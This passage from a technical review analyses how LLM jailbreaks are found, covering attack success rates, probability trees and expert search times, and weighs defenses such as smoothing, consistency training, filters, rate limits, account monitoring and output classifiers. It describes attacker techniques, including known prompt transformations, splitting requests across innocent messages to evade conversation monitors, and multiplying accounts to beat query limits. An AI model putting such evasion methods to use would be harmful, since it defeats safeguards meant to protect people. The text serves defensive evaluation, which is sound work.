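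Differences in noise make these models hard to compare, and equal noise wouldn't have fixed this because embeddings have different scales in different model families. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the noise moved the average α from 5.00 to 1.40, which is more than the difference between Gemma and Llama. Noise is less likely to explain Gemma's clearly positive average ln β, since the average stayed negative in all the fits for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that used Granite's labels. Gemma may really be different, but much of its apparent variation between prompts was sampling noise.

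### Harmful answers behind a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt fixed and examined the different answers a model might give. Their method builds a tree of possible openings to the answer. At each step it keeps the most likely next tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, up to two tokens, and it stops after eight steps. Another model judges each opening (at most 256), and the method adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

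Four models were tested on 100 harmful requests, first unmodified and then with 18 known transformations. For the transformed requests, the table gives the highest value that any of the 18 transformations produced.

| Model | Harmful when always choosing the likeliest token | Harm in the tree, unmodified request | Harm in the tree, worst of 18 transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
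| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

All four models appear perfectly safe in the first column, but Mistral and Llama differ a hundredfold in the second. Under the transformations, both Qwen models overtake Mistral. A low harm probability on the unmodified request therefore poorly predicts what an attacker can find with a short list of known changes.

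The transformations differed a lot in strength. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full answers for each of 540 combinations of request and transformation. Choosing the transformation with the highest tree value for each request gave 2.6 times the success rate of a random choice on Mistral and 7.4 times on Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio would have been 18 if only one transformation had worked on each request and the tree had always identified it. Harm on Qwen2.5-7B thus seems concentrated in a minority of transformations, much as Biroli found for noise.

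The tree values agreed moderately well with the share of sampled answers that a separate judge found harmful. The rank correlation was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.61 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Part of the disagreement may arise because the openings are only eight tokens long, or about half a sentence. This is enough to see whether a model has begun to comply, but often not enough to tell whether the finished answer would be harmful.

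The tree also discards the probability of every token it doesn't keep. If the two tokens it keeps cover 90% of the probability at every step, only 43% remains after eight steps. A model that spreads probability over many tokens can therefore get a lower value without being safer. Reporting how much probability each tree discarded would give an upper limit as well as a lower one.

Kapoor and colleagues did not test the models before safety training, so their results can't show what the training changed. After training, a fixed list of 18 changes was still enough to make harmful openings likely on three of the four models, without any step-by-step search.

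They also used the tree value to guide a search that branches over many rewrites. On Llama, a search guided by a judge's scores succeeded in 57.0% of runs, and one guided by tree values succeeded in 58.3%. At least one of the two succeeded in 78.4%. Two independent searches with those success rates would together reach 82%, so the gain from combining them could come from trying twice. Running the judge-guided search a second time would show whether the search guided by tree values finds prompts that the judge-guided one misses.

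### Comparing training methods on the same model

Comparing two differently trained versions of the same model reduces the influence of differences between developers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did this for three open models, training each with standard DPO and with a staged version. The table gives the ASR for gradient search and the average ASR across five kinds of attack.

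| Model | Gradient search, standard | Gradient search, staged | Average, standard | Average, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 23.6% | 10.4% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.6% | 13.4% | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 16.4% | 2.7% | 30.8% | 8.8% |

The staged training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for every attack on every model, but by very different amounts. The ASR fell most for searches that optimize the prompt directly. It fell least for rewriting by another model on LLaMA-3-8B, where the difference between the two training methods was within one standard deviation. The adaptive attacks ran afresh against each model, so the improvement doesn't come only from old jailbreaks no longer working.

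This uneven drop could mean that training made harmful prompts harder to reach by small steps. It could also mean that training shrank the harmful regions, because a rewrite changes much more of the prompt at once and may land directly in what remains of a region. Testing independent random variations of a prompt would help to separate these explanations, but none of the five attacks consists of such variations.

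The earlier comparison of Qwen3-4B with its safety-trained version comes closer, because it includes an attack that chooses templates at random. That attack's ASR fell only slightly, within sampling error for 200 requests, while the ASR for rewriting fell clearly. Those two results fit the third hypothesis, that training made harmful prompts harder to reach without making them much rarer, but the rise in the gradient search's ASR doesn't. The templates are also a narrow sample, since they come from known jailbreaks, and training might have changed the rest of the landscape more.

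Safety training may also protect against requests it doesn't include. *SoK* (2026) fine-tuned older models to test how much exposure to benchmark data explains the robustness of newer ones. The ASR fell by 27.9% on average on the HarmBench benchmark and by 26.1% on a new set of requests chosen to overlap with it as little as possible. The nearly equal drops suggest that the effect wasn't confined to familiar requests and ones close to them. Distance in a prompt landscape is a difference in wording, however, and these results don't show whether the effect also spread to unfamiliar ways of wording a request.

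### How long experts need

Outsiders usually can't compare the most capable models before and after safety training. Government testers have instead measured how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two such tests for biological misuse, on systems released six months apart. Finding a jailbreak took ten minutes in the first test and more than seven hours in the second.

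The testers succeeded both times, and have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The testers' success rules out the simplest form of the first hypothesis. If the newer safeguards had divided every prompt's harm probability by 40, no prompt could have worked more than 2.5% of the time, and the testers would not have found a reliable jailbreak.

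The remaining explanations are harder to separate. A 40-fold increase in an expert's time could mean that working prompts are 40 times rarer, if the expert tries unrelated ideas, or that fewer steps give useful feedback, if the expert improves a prompt step by step. The first test also used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak, so some of the extra time comes from having to discover a jailbreak rather than look one up. A developer can force attackers to do this by blocking the known jailbreaks, even if many others remain.

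Luck also matters, because each time comes from a single test. If the expert had the same chance of success every minute, the time to a first success would follow an exponential distribution. Two times that differ by a factor of 42 would then be compatible with average times that differ by anything from 8% to more than a thousandfold. The direction of the change is fairly clear, but the figure of 40 is very uncertain.

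The time also depends on the subject. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said the effort took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reports that in a more recent test on cyberattacks, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

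### Training or added filters?

Tests of deployed systems measure more than the effects of the model's training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes safety training, a monitor that reads conversations, and actions against individual users as separate safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress it observed to several causes, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

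A filter can have the same visible effects as safety training. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers regardless of the prompt, the measured harm probability of every prompt falls by a factor of 20, although the model hasn't changed. If it blocks some kinds of prompt completely, whole regions disappear from the measured landscape. Filters may also explain part of the gap between subjects, since developers often design them for one kind of misuse.

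In tests of the model alone, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for the improvement. The share of requests that the model doesn't refuse therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, nearly a factor of five. This is good evidence that training helped against the jailbreaks in those tests. But if OpenAI collected those jailbreaks from attacks on earlier models, new ones might work more often.

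GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% contrasts with the tests by Timm and colleagues, in which none of 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak components was universal against that system, even for cyberattacks. Those tests went through OpenAI's public interface, where filters could also block a request or an answer. OpenAI had strengthened those filters for GPT-5.6 and says it then invested more in the model itself for Astra. Filters probably accounted for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance in these tests, although the two sets of jailbreaks differ and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless.

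Timm and colleagues also tested two versions of Grok with the same combinations. Of the combinations an expert chose, ten were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. The improvement was therefore limited to biological threats, and the test can't show whether it came from a change to the model or to a filter.

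The results from Biroli and from Kapoor and colleagues don't have this problem, because both studies ran open models without added filters. This makes them better evidence about training, but only for much smaller models.

### Which hypotheses the evidence can separate

The table lists what each comparison can show about the effect of safety training.

| Comparison | Rarer? | Smaller regions? | Harder to reach? |
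|---|---|---|---|
| Biroli, base and instruct versions | Yes, for random noise | Only the share of variations above a threshold | No direct test |
| Kapoor and colleagues, four models | No version before training | No | No |
| Qwen3-4B and its safety-trained version | Little change for known templates | No | Conflicting results |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | No random draws | No | Consistent with it, but also with smaller regions |
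| UK AI Security Institute, expert time | Rules out uniform scaling for the whole system | No | Can't separate it from rarity |

Safety training probably makes harmful output rarer around a given request, though unevenly. None of the comparisons here include measurements of connected regions before and after training, and the evidence on local search is mixed.

A developer could answer this question for a small model by saving a copy just before safety training. Running the ten-feature test proposed for correlation length on the saved copy and the trained model would take about 7.9 million completions in total. The evaluator could then scale down the pre-training scores to match the post-training average, as in the invented example, and compare the region sizes and search success they give with those from the real post-training scores. Simulating the searches would need no further completions,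 because the evaluator would already have a score for every version a search could visit.

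## What the landscape implies for defenses

Defenders have to choose safeguards before anyone has measured a full landscape, but they can often work out which part of it a safeguard would change. Safety training lowers the probability of harm. Other methods make a model treat similar prompts alike, so that a jailbreak can't depend on its exact wording. A service can also limit how many attempts each user gets, or withhold the feedback that guides a search, for instance by giving the same short refusal every time.

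The value of each change depends on the attacker. In the earlier example with 100-token strings, removing the gradual rise in score increased the number of queries a step-by-step search needed from about 130 to 8 million, but independent random draws needed only 1.2 million. Because the attacker can switch to random draws, hiding feedback multiplies the number of queries needed by about 9,000 at most. A service that allows each account a few hundred queries a day can make 1.2 million queries impractical, but the limit doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the model.

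### Averaging over altered copies

Some jailbreaks fail if a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found this in suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that a gradient-guided search adds to a harmful request. The suffixes had an attack success rate of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two older open models. Randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could lower the rate below 1%.

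The SmoothLLM defense uses the fragility of adversarial prompts to small character changes. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and collects the model's answers. A judge labels the answers, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. With two copies and 10% of characters swapped, the attack success rate fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1%.

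This kind of defense, called randomized smoothing, replaces a prompt's score with one that depends on the average score of nearby prompts, which are altered copies of the original. If each copy has a 10% chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that most of ten copies get one is about 0.01%. If each has a 70% chance, that figure is 85%. Smoothing therefore removes isolated peaks but can make harmful answers more likely in broad harmful regions.

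In the invented table of eight versions, version 111 has a 0.60 probability of eliciting a harmful response, but its three neighbors average about 0.10. If we change one random feature in each of ten copies of 111, the chance that most of them elicit harmful responses is about 1 in 8,000.

The original guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that a suffix always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success fades gradually instead. For random swaps on Llama 2, they fitted

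ASR after *k* changes ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

The attack success rate (ASR) falls toward about 1.3%, and the part above that level shrinks to 37% of its size every 2.7 characters. This 2.7-character scale resembles a correlation length, but it describes the area around known jailbreaks, not around typical prompts.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra then base a weaker guarantee on this curve. In their example, a suffix with six or more changed characters succeeds at most 5% of the time. But the curve averages over many suffixes, while SmoothLLM takes a majority vote over edited copies of a prompt with one suffix. If every suffix had a 5% chance of working on each copy, ten copies would produce a harmful majority about three times in a million. The average would also be 5% if one suffix in twenty worked after any edit and the rest always failed, but then 5% of attacks would get through. Reporting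 each suffix's success rate after editing would distinguish these cases.

Jailbreaks written in fluent language are harder to disrupt. SmoothLLM only halved the ASR on Vicuna and GPT-4 against an attack that uses another model to rewrite requests, although it cut the ASR on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses on six open models, using 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources, and found that random character edits raised the ASR. A majority vote would raise the ASR if most of the edited copies still worked, but the edits might also have turned some refusals into answers, as in best-of-N sampling. Robey and colleagues noticed that some judges count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak.

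Pratap and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. It detected nothing in 3,000 records, even though the jailbreaks in their audit weren't adapted to the defenses. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) similarly found that such a filter gave the best protection against gradient-guided search but none against rewriting.

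*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces character edits with changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. This changes which prompts count as neighbors, and it helps only if jailbreaks are isolated among their new neighbors. Pratap and colleagues included this defense in their audit and concluded that fluent jailbreaks violate its assumptions too.

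Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive test, optimizing suffixes with gradients from a stand-in for the defended system. These suffixes did no better than non-adaptive ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because gradient masking could produce the same result. An adaptive test should also include searches that need no gradients, as Nasr and colleagues' test did.

Smoothing also takes more compute, because the model has to answer every copy, and it can reduce accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Smoothing also needs a judge to label the answers. A defender whose judge is good enough for this could use it to check a single answer, with far less compute.

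### Training the same refusal across wordings

Consistency training is meant to make a model less sensitive to how a request is worded. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) pairs a plain request with the same request inside a jailbreak. One of its methods trains the model to give the jailbreak version the same answer it gave the plain request.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use fresh answers instead of recorded ones. At each step, the model being trained answers the jailbreak. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to give the same answer. For each token of the answer, the training signal is

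δ = log P(token | jailbreak) − log P₀(token | plain request)

where P is the probability under the model being trained and P₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. Training lowers the average δ, so the model learns to avoid answers that the frozen copy would rarely give to the plain request.

This method pulls every wording's score toward that of the plain request. If it worked perfectly on the invented table, with 000 as the plain request, all eight versions would have a harm probability of 0.02. The total would fall from 1.10 to 0.16, but at least one of ten random draws would still succeed 18% of the time. The method can't be expected to make a model safer than it is on the plain request.

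Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The tests used a fixed set of jailbreaks and an adaptive attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning against each defended model separately. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Model | Fixed set: untrained | Fixed set: recorded answers | Fixed set: fresh answers | Adaptive: recorded answers | Adaptive: fresh answers |
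|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | about 12% | about 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | about 4% | about 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | near 0% | near 0% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded on an average of 97% of requests against the untrained models. For models trained on recorded answers, the paper reports an average of 5% in its results, 13% in its abstract and 87% in its introduction. Only the 5% figure is consistent with the results for individual models.

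The near-zero success rates are impressive, but they might partly reflect the attacker's lack of feedback. If a defended model refuses almost everything, nearly all attempts get the same score, and the attacker has little to learn from. The fixed set is useful here because those jailbreaks didn't come from a search against the defended models. Best-of-N sampling before and after training would better test whether harmful responses became rarer. Even zero successes on 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

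The drawbacks depend on the training method. Training on recorded answers reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to single digits on three general tests and made it refuse many more harmless requests. Training on fresh answers preserved much more of its ability but takes more compute, because the model has to generate new answers at every step. Han and colleagues didn't compare either method with other kinds of safety training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO).

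### Can a continuous filter remove a harmful region?

An input filter rewrites prompts before the model sees them, and it is continuous if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. Munshi and colleagues, who mapped harmful regions on a grid, argue that no continuous filter can remove those regions without changing safe prompts. Their argument builds on theorems that Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues proved in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) and verified with a computer proof checker.

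A prompt counts as harmful if its score exceeds 0.5. Suppose a prompt scores exactly 0.5 and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The filter leaves those safe prompts unchanged, so by continuity it must leave that prompt unchanged too.

Now suppose that the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and that the filter increases the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of *K*. After filtering, a harmful prompt *x* is at most *K* times as far from *z* as before, so

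*f*(*D*(*x*)) ≥ 0.5 − *L*·*K*·dist(*x*, *z*)

A harmful prompt very close to the boundary therefore can't become much safer than the boundary itself.

But this doesn't mean that the harmful region survives, because the right-hand side is below 0.5 for every harmful prompt. Imagine prompts on a line from 0 to 1, each with a score equal to its position. A continuous filter could leave every prompt up to 0.5 unchanged and move each prompt *x* above 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Every harmful prompt would then score below 0.5, and only the prompt at exactly 0.5 would stay on the threshold.

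Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition to prove that harmful prompts survive. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance among the moves the filter makes. The filter moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1)·dist(*x*, *z*), so *x* remains harmful if

*f*(*x*) > 0.5 + ℓ(*K* + 1)·dist(*x*, *z*)

The score has to rise away from the boundary faster than ℓ(*K* + 1). On the line, it rises at a rate of 1, but ℓ(*K* + 1) is 2, so the condition fails.

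Munshi and colleagues instead require ℓ(*K* + 1) to be less than the height of the harmful region above the threshold, which they estimate at 0.375. Their map is a square with sides of length 1, so a filter can't move a prompt farther than 1.41. If it made even one prompt in the region safe, ℓ would be at least 0.375/1.41, or about 0.27. *K* is at least 1 because the filter leaves safe prompts where they are, so ℓ(*K* + 1) would be at least 0.53, which is more than 0.375. The condition can therefore hold only if the filter makes no prompt in the region safe, which is what they set out to prove.

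They also tested three filters on Llama-3-8B and report no violations of the first bound. With their estimates for the perplexity filter, *L* = 6.75 and *K* = 21.39, the bound is negative at any distance beyond 0.0035, less than a tenth of the width of a grid cell. Scores can't be negative, so almost any result would satisfy the bound, even a completely safe map.

The counts in the table follow from the percentages they report.

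| Filter | Filled cells | Harmful cells | Original 370 harmful cells still harmful | Distance where the bound reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 394 | 370 | | |
| Perplexity | 329 | 310 | 283 (76.5%) | 0.0035 |
| Paraphrasing | 318 | 283 | 259 (70.0%) | 0.0032 |
| Constitutional rewriting | 117 | 107 | 101 (27.3%) | 0.0056 |

Constitutional rewriting edits prompts according to written principles. Munshi and colleagues emphasize that this method lowered the harmful share of filled cells only from 93.9% to 91.5%. But it also left far fewer cells filled, so the number of harmful cells fell by 71%.

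The empty cells may be unsafe, but they may also include the cells where a filter worked best. The study's settings include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05, which may mean that prompts scoring below 0.05 don't fill a cell.

The filters also probably don't meet the theorem's assumptions. A perplexity filter that blocks everything above a cutoff is not continuous, although any finite sample of prompts will give a finite estimate of *K*. A paraphraser changes safe prompts as well as harmful ones, which the theorem allows only in a version where safe prompts keep their scores.

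Bhatt and colleagues simulated filters on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 66 harmful cells. Filters that could move a prompt by up to one, three, five or eight grid steps left 55, 29, 3 and 0 harmful cells, so in this simulation a filter that makes large enough changes can remove them all. The theorem doesn't cover these filters because they jump between cells, and they move points on a map without rewriting any text.

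The theorem shows that if prompts form a connected space containing both safe and harmful ones, no continuous filter can both leave safe prompts unchanged and bring every prompt strictly below the threshold. This limit matters little if answers at the threshold are harmless. The theorem also doesn't cover safety training, output filters or classifiers that block prompts outright.

Real text is discrete, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets. In that version, a filter that makes every prompt safe without changing the safe ones must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This doesn't stop a filter from working in practice, since it can replace every harmful prompt with the same harmless one.

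### Uneven barriers

A defender with limited resources could make all harmful requests about equally hard to jailbreak or focus on making some of them harder. Biroli finds that, for the same average effective barrier, uneven barriers make a model safer against attackers with many attempts but less safe against attackers with few.

For example, the three invented requests with harm probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% have the same average barrier as three requests at 1% each, because effective barriers are logarithmic.

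| Draws per request | Success with even barriers | Success with uneven barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 58% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 88% |

Uneven barriers do worse at small budgets because we held the average *logarithm* of the harm probability fixed. If we instead hold the average harm probability at 3.7%, uneven barriers protect better for any number of draws above one. After ten draws, for example, attacks would succeed 31% of the time on three equal requests and 25% of the time on the uneven ones.

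Neither comparison takes into account what the requests ask for. A model with the highest barriers on help with biological weapons and lower ones on mild insults would rate equally well in both comparisons if those barriers were swapped, even though the first arrangement makes more sense. Biroli also doesn't offer a training method that controls the spread.

### Limiting attempts and checking answers

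If training has made harmful output harder to reach without making it much rarer, safety depends on stopping the search before it succeeds. From the rates they measured, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search takes on average about 16 combinations of jailbreak components for Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278. An attacker can then reuse or share the jailbreak, so the defender also has to notice and block it quickly.

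A query limit alone does little if attackers can open more accounts. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker limited to 20 attempts succeeds 18% of the time. Twenty accounts with the same limit raise this to 98%. The limit should also count regenerated answers because, in Biroli's model, the first few completions of the same prompt help an attacker about as much as new variations do.

Monitoring whole accounts can reveal a search before it succeeds, because step-by-step search tends to leave a trail of similar, refused prompts. But attackers can split a harmful request across several innocent-looking messages. Pratap and colleagues found that a monitor that added up evidence over a conversation missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

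Output classifiers check the model's answer, so they can catch harmful content however unusual the prompt was. Their main drawback is false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 answers is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful answers but flags 0.5% of harmless ones. About 98% of the answers it flags will then be harmless.

A user of this system who received 200 harmless answers would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so suspending accounts after a single flag would be unreasonable. Waiting for five flags would lower the chance to about 0.4% if false alarms were independent, but they probably aren't, because a nurse asking about overdoses or a security researcher studying malware would get flagged far more often than other users. Account monitoring also requires companies to keep and analyze private conversations.

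Timm and colleagues recommend screening a model's input, reasoning and output separately. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful answers will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same answers. Developers therefore need to test the filters together as well as individually.

Developers can't enforce any of these measures on open models, which people download and run themselves, so they have to rely mostly on training.

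### What evaluators should report

Evaluators could make defenses much easier to compare by reporting the same few measurements with and without each defense. The report by Timm and colleagues is a good precedent because it includes random and expert-guided combinations, confidence intervals and costs, although it leaves out adaptive searches.

| Measurement | What to report | Error it helps to prevent |
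|---|---|---|
| Random-sampling rate | Harm probability over the same random variations of each request, for at least two ways of varying it | Mistaking a harder search for rarer harm |
| Several classes of search | ASR for gradient-guided search where possible, rewriting by another model, random combinations and human experts, each adapted to the defense | Mistaking the failure of one search for safety |
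| Budget curves | ASR after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, with the total compute or cost | Ranking defenses by an arbitrary number of attempts |
| Judge audit | Human labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged answers, with and without the defense | Mistaking a change in judge errors for a change in harm |
| Over-refusal | Refusals of harmless requests and their paraphrases, and results on ordinary tasks | Calling a model safe because it refuses too much |

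Measuring the random-sampling rate with 100 requests, 100 variations of each request and ten completions per variation would take 100,000 completions per system. Evaluators should publish the distribution across requests and variations as well as the average, and state the model version, temperature and strength of the variations. They should also test the defended model with jailbreaks found on the undefended one.

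The judge audit may need more human labels than evaluators expect. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged answers are harmful would take around 3,000 labels, even if reviewers found no harmful answers among them. The defended system needs its own audit because defenses can change the kinds of answers a model gives. Smoothing, for example, can produce confused replies to garbled prompts.

An average rate isn't enough to measure over-refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that a defense can look good overall while the model answers one harmless request and refuses a close paraphrase of it. Reporting how often this happens would show whether the defense had made the landscape of harmless prompts more rugged.

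Evaluators can publish all these measurements without releasing a working jailbreak. Timm and colleagues shared unredacted transcripts only with the affected companies, and Munshi and colleagues released their maps without the prompts behind them.
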